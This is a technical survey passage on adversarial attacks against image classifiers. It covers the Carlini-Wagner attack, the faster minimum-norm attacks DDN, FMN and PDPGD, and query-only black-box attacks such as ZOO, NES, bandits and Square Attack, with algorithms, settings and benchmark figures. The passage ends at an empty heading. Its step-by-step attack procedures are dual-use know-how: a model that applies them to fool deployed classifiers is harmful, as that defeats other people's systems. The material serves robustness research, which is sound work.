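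A small example shows what $c$ does. Suppose the margin is 2, and moving the image a distance $s$ in the best direction lowers it by $4s$. The smallest successful perturbation then has length 0.5. The objective is

$$s^2 + c \max(2 - 4s,\, 0)$$

Before the boundary, the slope of the objective is $2s - 4c$. If $c$ is 0.1, the minimum is at $s = 0.2$, where the margin is still 1.2, so the attack fails. Once $c$ reaches 0.25, the minimum is at $s = 0.5$, the smallest change that reaches the boundary, and it stays there however large $c$ becomes.

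In a real network, a large $c$ makes the penalty dominate the first steps, so the descent lowers $f$ by the fastest route, regardless of distance, and can end at an adversarial example much farther away than necessary. Carlini and Wagner tried values from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST. The attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1, and it always succeeded with $c$ above 1 but produced larger perturbations. The smallest $c$ that worked was usually a good choice, giving a perturbation within 5% of the best one in 70% of cases and within 30% in 98% of cases.

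That value varies widely between images. Rony and colleagues found that the best $c$ for individual MNIST images ranged from $2^{-11}$ (about 0.0005) to $2^5$ (32), and that adversarially trained networks often needed higher values. The attack therefore runs a binary search for every image, with a complete run of gradient descent for each $c$ it tries. It lowers $c$ after a success and raises it after a failure. In the example above, a search between 0 and 1 would try 0.5 (success), 0.25 (success), 0.125 (failure) and 0.1875 (failure), closing in on 0.25.

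### Keeping the pixels valid

The altered image must still have values between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner compared three ways of ensuring this:

- Clip the image after every step, as PGD does. This can work badly with optimisers that use momentum, because the clipping changes the image without changing the running averages that determine the next step.
- Leave the values free and clip them only inside $f$. If a value drifts up to 1.3, small changes to it no longer affect the clipped image. Its derivative is zero, and the descent may never bring it back.
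- Change the variables, so that every possible setting gives a valid image.

They adopted the change of variables. For each pixel value the attack optimises a new number $u_i$, from which it computes

$$x'_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(u_i) + 1\big)$$

The function $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, so $x'_i$ lies between 0 and 1. A $u_i$ of 0 gives a pixel value of 0.5, 1.1 gives 0.9, and 2.3 gives 0.99. Pure black and pure white would need an infinite $u_i$, so the implementation stretches the scale very slightly. Pixel values near 0 or 1 also change more slowly as $u_i$ changes. The slope of $x'_i$ with respect to $u_i$ is $2x'_i(1-x'_i)$, which is 0.5 for a mid-grey value but only 0.02 for a value of 0.99.

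### The whole procedure

With these parts in place, the L2 attack on one image runs as follows:

1. Convert the original image to the variables $u$ and choose a small starting value for $c$, such as 0.01.
2. Run the network forward and backward to get the gradient of the objective with respect to $u$.
3. Update $u$ with the Adam optimiser.
4. If the network now gives the target label and the image is the closest success so far, save it.
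5. Repeat from line 2, up to 10,000 times.
6. Raise or lower $c$ according to whether the run succeeded, and start a new run, until the search steps run out.
7. Round the saved image to the 256 levels that an ordinary image file can store.

Plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam found equally good solutions, but Adam converged much faster. It came within 95% of the optimum in 1,000 iterations 92% of the time, so the limit of 10,000 is usually more than it needs.

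Rounding can undo an attack whose perturbations are this small. It barely affects FGSM with a budget of 0.1, which is more than 25 levels. Where rounding makes the Carlini-Wagner result worse, a greedy search changes pixel values one at a time, by one level each, until the attack works again. Carlini and Wagner report that this repair never failed.

Gradient descent can also get stuck in a poor local minimum, so the attack runs it from several random points in a ball around the original image. The ball's radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far.

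The remaining setting, $\kappa$, controls confidence. With $\kappa = 0$, the attack stops increasing the target's lead as soon as its logit is the largest. Setting $\kappa = 20$ makes it continue until the target's logit leads by 20, at which point the target is about 485 million times as probable as the runner-up. The perturbation is no longer minimal, but it's more likely to fool a second network that the attacker cannot inspect. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data and attacked one of them. The share of adversarial examples that also fooled the other rose steadily as $\kappa$ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%.

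### Seven losses, three ways of handling pixels

Carlini and Wagner chose the hinge by experiment. They tested seven versions of $f$ with each of the three ways of keeping pixels valid, on 1,000 instances. Each test used 20 search steps for $c$ and 10,000 iterations per step, or up to 200,000 gradients per instance. They published the MNIST figures and say the losses ranked the same on CIFAR-10.

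The table gives the mean distance for randomly chosen targets, with the success rate in brackets. Softplus, $\log(1+e^a)$, is a smooth version of the hinge.

| Loss | Change of variables | Clip inside the loss | Clip after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.35 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
| Gap between probabilities, hinge | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| Gap between probabilities, softplus | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
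| Target's probability short of 0.5, hinge | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| Logarithm of target's probability | 3.58 (100%) | 4.20 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |
| Gap between logits, hinge | 3.47 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) |
| Gap between logits, softplus | 3.53 (100%) | 4.14 (100%) | 3.43 (100%) |

These distances are probably squared, because elsewhere in the paper the finished attack has a mean L2 norm of 1.76 for random targets on MNIST, and 1.76 squared is 3.1. The means also cover only successful attacks. The 3.22 in the second row leaves out the 56% of instances on which the attack failed, so it doesn't show an improvement over the hinge on logits.

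Carlini and Wagner's table doesn't support their claim that cross-entropy is the worst of the seven loss functions. Cross-entropy succeeded every time, and if the reported distances are squared, its perturbations were only about 12% longer than those of the logit hinge. Only the three losses that use probabilities directly did badly. For the logit hinge, the method of keeping pixel values in range made little difference, though clipping after each step did slightly better than the change of variables.

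### Why the logits work better

Carlini and Wagner base their explanation on measurements along straight lines from original images to adversarial ones. The target class's logit changed almost linearly, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at first and then climbs steeply. They report that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss averaged about $2^{-20}$, or a millionth, around the original image and about $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example.

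The first step lowers the objective only if $c$ is larger than 1 divided by the gradient, or about a million. By the time the image nears the boundary, the gradient has grown about 500,000-fold and the same $c$ makes the penalty far outweigh the distance term, so no single $c$ suits the whole search. The gap between logits, by contrast, shrinks at a roughly constant rate, so a $c$ that balances the two terms at the start still balances them at the end.

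This argument holds for the losses that use probabilities directly, but for cross-entropy it depends on which class's probability the loss uses. As in PGD, the gradient starts tiny when the loss uses the true class, but not when it uses the target. With two classes and a margin of 14, the slope of the true-class loss with respect to the margin is about 0.0000008, and it rises to 0.5 at the boundary. Carlini and Wagner measured this same pattern. Their printed formula, 1 minus the cross-entropy, also makes sense only for the true class, because minimising it raises the cross-entropy. Their explanation therefore fits an untargeted attack much better than a targeted one.

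Ozbulak and colleagues tested targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. When every step added the same amount of perturbation, descent on the target's cross-entropy changed the label after 55 steps on average, compared with 95 for descent on the gap between logits. This shows that cross-entropy works well for reaching a target, but not that it would beat the hinge inside the Carlini-Wagner objective, because the experiment had no distance penalty and so no $c$ to choose.

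### The L-infinity and L0 versions

Carlini and Wagner got very poor results when they tried to make an L-infinity attack by replacing the squared length with $\|\delta\|_\infty$. The L-infinity norm depends only on the largest change, so its gradient is zero for every other pixel value. Suppose two values have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. The penalty pushes down only the 0.50, while $f$ can push the 0.49 up. After one step the changes may be 0.49 and 0.50, and the next step swaps them back.

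Their solution is a threshold $\tau$ that penalises every large change at once:

$$c\, f(x+\delta) + \sum_i \max(|\delta_i| - \tau,\, 0)$$

The threshold $\tau$ starts at 1. Whenever the attack finds a solution in which every change is below $\tau$, it multiplies $\tau$ by 0.9 and continues from that solution. It stops when it can no longer get every change below $\tau$. Lowering $\tau$ from 1 to 8/255 takes 33 reductions. The constant $c$ starts very low and doubles after every failure.

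The L0 norm counts how many pixels have changed, regardless of how much. It has no useful gradient, so the attack works by elimination:

1. Run the L2 attack, allowing it to change every pixel.
2. Estimate how much each pixel contributed by multiplying its change by the gradient of $f$ at the adversarial image.
3. Restore the pixel that contributed least to its original value and freeze it there.
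4. Run the L2 attack again on the pixels that are still free, starting from the last solution. Stop when it fails.

The gradient in the second line matters because the attack altered 1.5 times as many pixels when Carlini and Wagner simply froze the pixel with the smallest change. Even with the gradient, the set of altered pixels is hard to reduce further but may not be the smallest possible.

### What the search costs

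Each iteration of the Carlini-Wagner attack requires one forward and one backward pass, the same as a PGD step. But nine search steps of 10,000 iterations can require up to 90,000 gradients per image, compared with 20 for a 20-step PGD run. Rony and colleagues let runs stop early and still counted an average of 54,007 gradients per image on MNIST, 36,009 on CIFAR-10 and 21,309 on ImageNet. Attacking 1,000 ImageNet images took them more than 35 hours on one graphics card.

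Ozbulak and colleagues attribute the attack's slowness to its extensive search rather than to the hinge loss, which took only about 3% longer to compute than the fastest loss they tested.

The comparison with PGD also depends on how many budgets the experimenter wants to test. One PGD run gives robust accuracy at a single budget, while one minimum-norm run gives it at every budget. Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) stress this advantage in *HO-FMN*. Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, timed both kinds of attack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. A thorough PGD test, with 500 steps, 100 restarts and five budgets, took 12,267 seconds. The Carlini-Wagner attack took 15,230 seconds, only about 24% longer.

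Tuning is a more serious weakness. Brendel and colleagues found that a learning rate ten times too large or too small made the attack almost 50% worse, and that bigger errors disabled it. Even when they tuned the attack for each image, it sometimes stopped far from the minimum. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, its median perturbation had an L2 norm of 3.24. Brendel's attack, which starts from an image with a wrong label and follows the decision boundary towards the original, reached 1.15. On the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group the figures were 0.75 and 0.72, so the failure on MNIST is due more to that network than to a general weakness of the attack.

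### Later attacks without the search for c

The decoupled direction and norm attack, or DDN, does away with the penalty. Rony and colleagues use the gradient only to choose the direction of the perturbation, and set its length $\epsilon$ by a separate rule. Each iteration takes a step of length $\alpha$ along the cross-entropy gradient $g$, then rescales the whole perturbation:

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad x' = x + \epsilon \frac{\delta}{\|\delta\|_2}$$

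The length $\epsilon$ shrinks by 5% if the current image fools the network and grows by 5% otherwise. From a starting length of 1, two successes give 0.95 and then 0.9025, and a failure after that gives 0.948. Near the boundary, successes and failures alternate, and each pair multiplies the length by $0.95 \times 1.05 = 0.9975$, so the search becomes finer. Cross-entropy gradients can start tiny and grow, but dividing the gradient by its own length removes this problem, provided the gradient has not rounded to zero.

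The savings are very large. The table compares untargeted attacks on undefended networks, using 1,000 images. Every attack succeeded on every image, except that DDN missed 0.4% of the ImageNet images.

| Dataset | Carlini-Wagner: mean L2 | Time | DDN, 100 steps: mean L2 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.396 | 857 s | 1.456 | 1.5 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.154 | 1,793 s | 0.150 | 4.7 s |
| ImageNet | 0.469 | 127,756 s | 0.383 | 594 s |

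On MNIST, the long Carlini-Wagner search still finds slightly smaller perturbations than DDN. On ImageNet, its perturbations are much larger than DDN's, even though it uses more than 200 times as much computing time. With 300 steps, DDN succeeded on every ImageNet image and reduced the mean perturbation size to 0.375.

DDN works only for the L2 norm. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to the L0, L1 and L-infinity norms (L1 is the sum of the absolute changes). Its attack, FMN, projects the perturbation back to size $\epsilon$ only when it exceeds $\epsilon$, whereas DDN always rescales it to exactly $\epsilon$. FMN also follows the gradient of the margin instead of that of the cross-entropy loss.

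FMN needs no starting value for $\epsilon$. Until it finds an adversarial example, it estimates the remaining distance by dividing the margin by the size of the gradient. In the earlier example, with a margin of 2 and a gradient of length 4, the first estimate is 0.5, which is exact for a linear model. After the first success, $\epsilon$ shrinks or grows by a small percentage, as in DDN, but this percentage declines towards zero, which reduces the oscillation across the boundary.

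Pintor and colleagues counted how many queries each attack needed to come within 10% of the result it reached after 1,000 queries. On an undefended MNIST network, FMN needed 16 queries and the Carlini-Wagner attack needed 110. On the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, FMN needed 94 and Carlini-Wagner needed 799.

They also compared FMN with PGD at fixed budgets on two ImageNet networks, with 1,000 queries each. FMN did better in five of the six comparisons and tied in the sixth. At an L2 budget of 0.15, for example, it fooled a ResNet-18 on 65.8% of images, against 61.7% for PGD. A minimum-norm attack can therefore match PGD at a fixed budget, the problem PGD is designed to solve. However, the L-infinity results have little practical meaning, because the budget was only 0.0004, about a tenth of the smallest change that an 8-bit image can store.

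Mura and colleagues later modified FMN so that its loss, optimiser and step schedule can each be swapped for alternatives. An automatic search then picks the settings that give the smallest median perturbation on the model under test.

Matyasko and Chau instead kept the penalty and described the attack as a game between two players. One changes the image to lower the objective, and the other changes the weight on the classification loss. After each step, the weight rises if the image is still classified correctly and falls if it isn't, so a single run replaces the whole binary search. The image update uses a smooth loss because it needs a gradient, but the weight update depends only on whether the image is misclassified.

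For norms without a useful gradient, the PDPGD attack alternates between a gradient step on the classification loss alone and an exact formula, called a proximal operator, that shrinks the perturbation in the chosen norm. For L0, the formula sets every change below a threshold to zero. For L-infinity, it lowers the largest changes to a common ceiling. If the changes are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.10 and the operator may remove 0.05 in total, the result is 0.47, 0.47 and 0.10. Lowering the large changes together prevents the oscillation that Carlini and Wagner needed a shrinking threshold to avoid.

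PDPGD gave the lowest average robust accuracy in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and norm. The exception was L-infinity on a reduced version of ImageNet, where PGD gave 27.39% and PDPGD gave 27.54%.

Each of these attacks returns only an upper bound on the true minimum, as *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) points out. Running several attacks and keeping the smallest successful change for each image can tighten the bound. Rony and colleagues did this on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, using DDN, the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool. DeepFool repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps to the estimated boundary. The median L2 norm was 2.11 for the Carlini-Wagner attack, 1.90 for DDN, and 1.83 when the smallest of the three changes was kept for each image.

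## Attacking through queries alone: ZOO and its successors

The Carlini-Wagner attack needs the network's logits and a backward pass, so only someone with a copy of the network can run it. ZOO performs the same search using only the probabilities that a classifier returns for each submitted image. The name stands for zeroth order optimization, which uses a function's values but not its gradient.

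### The same loss without the logits

Chen and colleagues keep the Carlini-Wagner objective, which is the squared length of the perturbation plus $c$ times a hinge, but compute the hinge from log-probabilities:

$$f(x') = \max\big(\max_{i \ne t} \log p_i(x') - \log p_t(x'),\; -\kappa\big)$$

They took logarithms because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability, which swamps the differences among the rest. The logarithm actually does more than this, because it recovers the original loss exactly. The softmax gives $\log p_i = z_i - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The sum is the same for every class, so it cancels:

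$$\log p_i - \log p_t = z_i - z_t$$

For the cat photograph, the logarithm of 0.876 minus that of 0.118 is 2, the same as the gap between the logits, 5 and 3. An attacker who sees only probabilities can therefore still compute the gap between logits, provided the classifier reports enough digits. If it rounds the target's probability to zero, its logarithm is minus infinity and small changes to the image no longer give a usable difference.

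### Estimating a slope from two queries

To replace the backward pass, ZOO nudges one pixel value up and down and compares the results. If $F$ is the whole objective and $e_i$ is an image that is 1 at value $i$ and 0 everywhere else, the estimated slope is

$$\hat g_i = \frac{F(x + h e_i) - F(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

with $h = 0.0001$. The error of this estimate shrinks with $h^2$, apart from rounding. But $h$ is only about a fortieth of the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store. If the attacker had to submit ordinary image files, the two queries would usually round to the same picture and the difference would be zero. The published attack therefore needs a classifier that accepts unrounded pixel values.

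One more query, at the current image, gives the second derivative:

$$\hat h_i = \frac{F(x + h e_i) - 2F(x) + F(x - h e_i)}{h^2}$$

The result of this extra query can be reused for every pixel value, since $F(x)$ is the same for all of them. Chen and colleagues use the second derivative in a version called ZOO-Newton, which changes pixel value $i$ by $-\eta\,\hat g_i/\hat h_i$, where $\eta$ is the step size. When $\hat h_i$ is zero or negative, ZOO-Newton takes an ordinary gradient step instead.

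The one-pixel example from the discussion of FGSM, with margin $0.2 - d + 0.9d^2$, shows the appeal of Newton's method. At $d = 0.25$, the two differences give a slope of −0.55 and a second derivative of 1.8. With a step size of 1 and without the distance term, the update adds 0.306, which raises $d$ to 0.556, where the margin reaches its minimum of −0.078.

ZOO-Adam does not use the second derivative. It keeps separate running averages and a separate update count for each pixel value, because the attack updates different values at different times. The first update to any value moves it by almost exactly the step size, however steep the slope.

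Chen and colleagues found that Adam was usually faster than Newton's method and gave smaller perturbations. Rounding may be part of the reason. A ReLU network is linear over short distances, so the true second derivative is usually the 2 that comes from the perturbation's squared length. Estimating it means dividing by $h^2$, or $10^{-8}$, but 32-bit numbers near 1 are accurate only to about $10^{-7}$, so the rounding error can be several times larger than the second derivative itself.

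### What the queries add up to

Estimating a full gradient takes two queries per pixel value. On Inception-v3, a single step would take 536,406 queries, or about an hour and a half at 10 milliseconds each. ZOO picks 128 values at random, estimates their slopes with 256 queries, and updates only those values. Chen and colleagues chose 128 because a graphics card works most efficiently on batches.

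Their settings put an upper limit on the cost of attacking one image:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (Inception-v3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values per image | 784 | 3,072 | 268,203 |
| Queries for one full gradient | 1,568 | 6,144 | 536,406 |
| Iterations for each $c$ | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Queries for each $c$ | 768,000 | 256,000 | 384,000 |
| Values of $c$ tried | up to 9 | up to 9 | 1 (fixed at 10) |
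| Most queries per image | 6,912,000 | 2,304,000 | 384,000 |

On the two small datasets, a run can stop early if the loss has not fallen for 100 iterations, so many attacks use fewer queries than the limit. The limit is highest for the smallest images. It allows about 490 full gradients for each $c$ on MNIST and about 42 on CIFAR-10, but the whole ImageNet attack uses fewer queries than one full gradient would need.

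ZOO's running times understate how much computation it needs. An untargeted attack took 1.38 minutes on MNIST and 3.43 minutes on CIFAR-10, against 0.48 and 0.20 minutes for the white-box attack. The white-box attack ran for at most 1,000 iterations for each $c$, or 2,000 forward and backward passes. ZOO's limits are 384 times as high on MNIST and 128 times as high on CIFAR-10, but the running times differ by less because a graphics card evaluates the 256 queries of a batch in parallel. This would not lower the bill for an attacker who pays for each query.

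### Making large images manageable

With 192,000 updates for 268,203 values, ZOO could not change every value of an Inception-v3 image even once. Chen and colleagues therefore search for a small perturbation $y$ and enlarge it with a fixed function $D$:

$$\min_{y}\; \|D(y)\|_2^2 + c\, f(x + D(y))$$

The image keeps its full size. In ZOO's untargeted ImageNet attacks, $y$ is 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, and $D$ enlarges it by bilinear interpolation, the smooth blending that photo software uses to resize pictures. The attack therefore optimises 3,072 values, as many as in a CIFAR-10 image, so 1,500 iterations update each value about 62 times.

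The enlarged perturbation can vary only gradually, over distances of about nine pixels, and some images may have no nearby adversarial example of that kind. For difficult attacks, ZOO starts with the small $y$ and enlarges it when progress slows, first to 64 by 64 and then to 128 by 128, continuing each time from the perturbation already found. Chen and colleagues call this a hierarchical attack.

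ZOO also uses importance sampling at the two larger sizes. It divides the perturbation into regions, finds the largest recent change in each, and picks values more often from regions where that change is large. These regions tend to lie on the main object, and the corners of a photograph seldom matter much. At the smallest size, ZOO samples uniformly so that it explores the whole image first.

### How ZOO compared with the white-box attack

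Chen and colleagues ran ZOO and the Carlini-Wagner attack on the same networks. On the two small datasets, they used 200 images for untargeted attacks and 100 for targeted attacks, trying each of the nine wrong classes as the target for every image. They did not use the reduced search or importance sampling on these datasets, and on MNIST they clipped pixel values instead of using the tanh variables. On ImageNet they tested 150 images. The ZOO figures are for the Adam version.

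| Dataset and goal | Carlini-Wagner: success | Mean L2 | ZOO: success | Mean L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 100% | 1.481 | 100% | 1.496 |
| MNIST, targeted | 100% | 2.007 | 98.9% | 1.987 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 100% | 0.180 | 100% | 0.200 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 100% | 0.380 | 96.8% | 0.399 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 100% | 0.373 | 88.9% | 1.199 |

ZOO's perturbations for targeted MNIST attacks may be slightly smaller because its mean probably excludes the hardest 1.1% of cases. Otherwise, the two attacks perform similarly on the small datasets, which shows that estimating gradients does little harm when queries are plentiful. The much larger gap on ImageNet therefore probably comes from the coarse perturbation and the short run. Chen and colleagues expected more iterations to improve both figures.

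Earlier attacks without access to the target's gradients relied on a substitute model. The attacker trains a network to imitate the target, runs a white-box attack on it, and hopes that the resulting images also fool the target. In the same experiments, FGSM on a substitute fooled the CIFAR-10 network on 76.1% of images when any wrong class would do, but reached a chosen class only 11.5% of the time. The Carlini-Wagner attack on a substitute did worse, with 25.3% and 5.3%. The substitutes started from only 150 images, so these figures are a poor guide to what a better-equipped attacker could achieve.

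### From bagel to grand piano

Chen and colleagues tested the extra techniques on one photograph of a bagel that their untargeted attack had failed to get misclassified. Inception-v3 gave "bagel" a probability of 97.0% and their chosen target, "grand piano", a probability of 0.0006%. The search space grew from 32 by 32 to 64 by 64 after 2,000 iterations, and to 128 by 128 after 10,000. The full run of 20,000 iterations took about 260 minutes and 5.12 million queries.

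The attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. At the end, "grand piano" and "bagel" each had a probability of about 0.6%, with "grand piano" just ahead. The network's confidence had spread over many classes, and success did not require raising the target's probability further.

| Version of the attack | First success (iteration) | Final L2 |
|---|---|---|
| All techniques | 15,227 | 3.425 |
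| Without the hierarchical schedule | None | None |
| Without importance sampling | 17,403 | 3.635 |
| Without resetting Adam | 15,227 | 3.479 |

The last row shows that resetting Adam's running averages at the first success made the final perturbation slightly smaller. Once the target class is in the lead, the hinge term is flat and the search should only shrink the perturbation. Without a reset, the averages still contain old gradients, many from thousands of iterations earlier, which keep pushing the search towards the target.

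The schedule mattered most. Without it, the objective fell only from about 120 ($c = 10$ times the initial log-probability gap of 12) to 62 by the end of the run. Importance sampling saved 2,176 iterations, or about 557,000 queries. However, ZOO picks values at random, so the saving on this one image could be partly due to luck.

### Random directions

Queries can be expensive as well as slow. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues noted in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) that the image-recognition service Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the full 384,000 queries of a ZOO attack on ImageNet would cost more than $900.

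Their own attack changes all the pixel values at once. It adds random noise $u$ to the image, subtracts the same noise, and compares the target's probability $P$ in the two cases. Averaging over $n$ such pairs gives

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \big(P(x + \sigma u_k) - P(x - \sigma u_k)\big)\, u_k$$

Each entry of $u_k$ comes from a normal distribution, and $\sigma$ is 0.001. If the probability rises along $u_k$, the sum moves towards $u_k$, and otherwise away from it. This method is a form of natural evolution strategies (NES). The attack then gives PGD the sign of $\hat g$, where a white-box attacker would use the sign of the true gradient.

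With 50 queries per estimate and an L-infinity budget of 0.05, the attack made Inception-v3 predict a randomly chosen target class for 99.2% of 1,000 images. It used a median of 11,550 queries, or 231 estimates. When the attacker could see only the top class and its probability, a modified version succeeded on 93.6% of images with a median of 49,624 queries.

Ilyas and colleagues say that NES needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks such as ZOO. Its random directions don't explain the difference, because testing single pixel values, as ZOO does, would estimate the gradient about as accurately with the same number of queries. With 268,203 pixel values and 25 pairs of queries, each pair testing one random direction or one pixel value, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about 0.01 for either method, where 1 would mean the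 same direction and 0 a right angle.

The saving comes largely from NES solving an easier problem. An L-infinity budget limits only the size of the largest change, so the attacker can move every value at once, and a step can succeed even if barely more than half of the values move the right way. ZOO's objective penalises every change. A budget of 0.05 on Inception-v3 permits an L2 norm of up to 26, while ZOO's average there was 1.2. Ilyas and colleagues did not compare the two attacks directly, explaining that the norms differ and that ZOO's optimisation has a fixed budget, by which they probably mean a set number of iterations, not a limit on the perturbation.

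Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, measured how well such a step works when some of the signs are wrong. On ImageNet, they gave FGSM the correct sign for a random 20% of the gradient's values and random signs for the rest, so about 60% of the signs were correct. With a budget of 0.05, the single step still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images.

### AutoZOOM: random directions in a smaller space

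AutoZOOM keeps ZOO's objective, so it gives a fairer measure of what random directions can save. Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018), in *AutoZOOM*, a team that included several of ZOO's creators, estimate the gradient from the current image and one nearby point:

$$\hat g = b\,\frac{F(x + \beta u) - F(x)}{\beta}\, u$$

Here $u$ is a random direction of length 1, $\beta$ is a small distance, and $b$ sets the scale. Each estimate needs only two queries, compared with 256 for a ZOO iteration. AutoZOOM uses these rough estimates until it finds an adversarial example. It then shrinks the perturbation using more accurate estimates, each averaged over several directions.

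Averaged over all directions, the estimate equals the true gradient only if $b$ equals the number of dimensions, $d$, but a single estimate then has a very large error. Tu and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error and set $b$ to the number of sampled directions, $q$, which keeps the bound from growing with $d$. The bound does not show that the estimate is useful, since an estimate of zero would also satisfy it. In practice, the choice of $b$ matters little because Adam divides out the gradient's scale.

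AutoZOOM's case for a smaller search space is stronger. In the standard theory, an attack with estimated gradients needs a number of steps proportional to $d$ to reach a given accuracy. AutoZOOM therefore searches in a compressed space and expands each candidate to a full-size perturbation. It does this either by bilinear resizing, as in ZOO, or with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them. The attacker trains the autoencoder in advance on unlabelled pictures, so the training adds no queries.

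AutoZOOM used at least 93% fewer queries on average than ZOO on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with similar success rates and perturbations of the same size. The autoencoder saved more queries than resizing, though resizing needs no training.

### Reusing what earlier queries found: bandit attacks

An NES attack discards each gradient estimate after one step. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues ask whether this wastes information. They first argue that NES is close to the best possible method for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient, because it nearly matches least squares, the standard way to fit an unknown vector to a few measurements. The two methods give almost the same answer because a few random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. However, the paper's numerical bound on the difference is too loose to establish this, since for 100 queries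 on an ImageNet-sized image it exceeds any difference that could occur.

However, attackers do know something about the gradient. On ImageNet, the gradients at successive steps of an NES attack typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so the estimate from one step is a good first guess for the next. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradients, so an attacker can treat each tile of 6 by 6 pixels as a single value, which reduces the number of unknowns by a factor of 36.

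The resulting attack keeps a running guess $v$ of the gradient. In each round it draws a random direction $u$, adjusts the guess slightly towards it and slightly away from it, and tests both:

$$v \leftarrow v + \eta\,\frac{L(x + a(v + ru)) - L(x + a(v - ru))}{ar}\,u$$

The constants $a$ and $r$ set the size of the test steps. The guess moves towards whichever version raised the loss more, and the attack then moves the image one PGD step along the new guess. Each step takes two queries. The name comes from bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses an action and learns only the result of that choice.

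Ilyas and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 with 10,000 images and at most 10,000 queries per image. Under an L-infinity budget, NES failed on 22.2% of images and averaged 1,735 queries on the rest. The bandit attack failed on 4.6% and averaged 1,117. These averages understate the improvement, because the bandit average includes harder images on which NES failed. On the images where NES succeeded, the bandit attack averaged 703 queries.

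Neither attack was retuned for other networks. On VGG16, under an L2 budget, the bandit attack used about half as many queries as NES but failed on 17.2% of images, compared with 11.6% for NES.

### Square Attack: a search without gradients

Successful L-infinity perturbations usually change almost every value by the full $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. An attacker can therefore skip gradient estimation and choose between two signs for each value. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) does this for blocks of pixels, starting with a coarse grid and refining it. On CIFAR-10, this block search succeeded on more images than white-box PGD, which reached 47.2% with 20 queries, and NES, which reached 29.5% with an average of 2,872.

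Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, introduced, removes the fixed grid. Its L-infinity version works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifted by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random in every colour.
2. Pick a square at a random position and choose one sign per colour.
3. Set the perturbation inside the square to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ accordingly, and clip the image to valid values.
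4. Query the classifier. Keep the change if the margin falls, and undo it otherwise.
5. Stop if the label is wrong. Otherwise return to line 2.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. On a 299-by-299 image, the first square is 67 pixels wide. The program halves their area after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 iterations and several times after that, until the squares are about 4 pixels wide.

Squares work well against convolutional networks, whose first layer applies small square filters across the image. A change affects a filter most when it covers the filter's whole window, and for a given number of pixels, a square covers the most windows completely. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the attack needed an average of 73 queries with squares that had one sign per colour, 339 with scattered pixels that had one sign per colour, and 401 with scattered pixels that had independent signs.

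Starting from stripes also reduces the number of queries. Starting from random noise instead raised the average from 73 to 91 and the median from 11 to 26. On VGG-16 the median was a single query, so the stripes alone fooled the model on at least half of the images where the attack succeeded.

An L2 budget limits the total change, so enlarging the perturbation in one place means reducing it elsewhere. The L2 version of Square Attack erases the perturbation in one random window and uses the freed L2 norm to strengthen it in another.

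On 1,000 ImageNet images, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, Square Attack averaged 197 queries on Inception-v3 and failed on 0.3% of images. The bandit attack averaged 957 queries and failed on 3.4%. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) also found Square Attack far ahead of NES and the bandit attack. Changing several squares at once used many more queries and added almost no successes.

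Andriushchenko and colleagues left ZOO out of their comparison because minimum-norm attacks need far more queries, but their L2 results still allow a rough comparison. With an L2 budget of 5, Square Attack succeeded on 92.9% of Inception-v3 images and averaged 1,100 queries. ZOO succeeded on 88.9% with a limit of 384,000 queries, though its perturbations were only about a quarter as large.

| Attack | How it chooses a step | Queries per step | Problem solved |
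|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Slopes of 128 single values | 256 | Smallest perturbation |
| AutoZOOM | Slope along one random direction in a smaller space | 2 at first, more after a success | Smallest perturbation |
| NES | Slopes along 25 random directions | 50 | Fixed budget |
| Bandit attack | Correction to a running guess of the gradient | 2 | Fixed budget |
| Square Attack | Random square, kept if it helps | 1 | Fixed budget |

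An iteration limit therefore allows a different number of queries for each attack. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) makes the same point and limits attackers by queries instead. A limit of 1,500 iterations gives Square Attack about 1,500 queries and gives ZOO 384,000.

### Recent query counts

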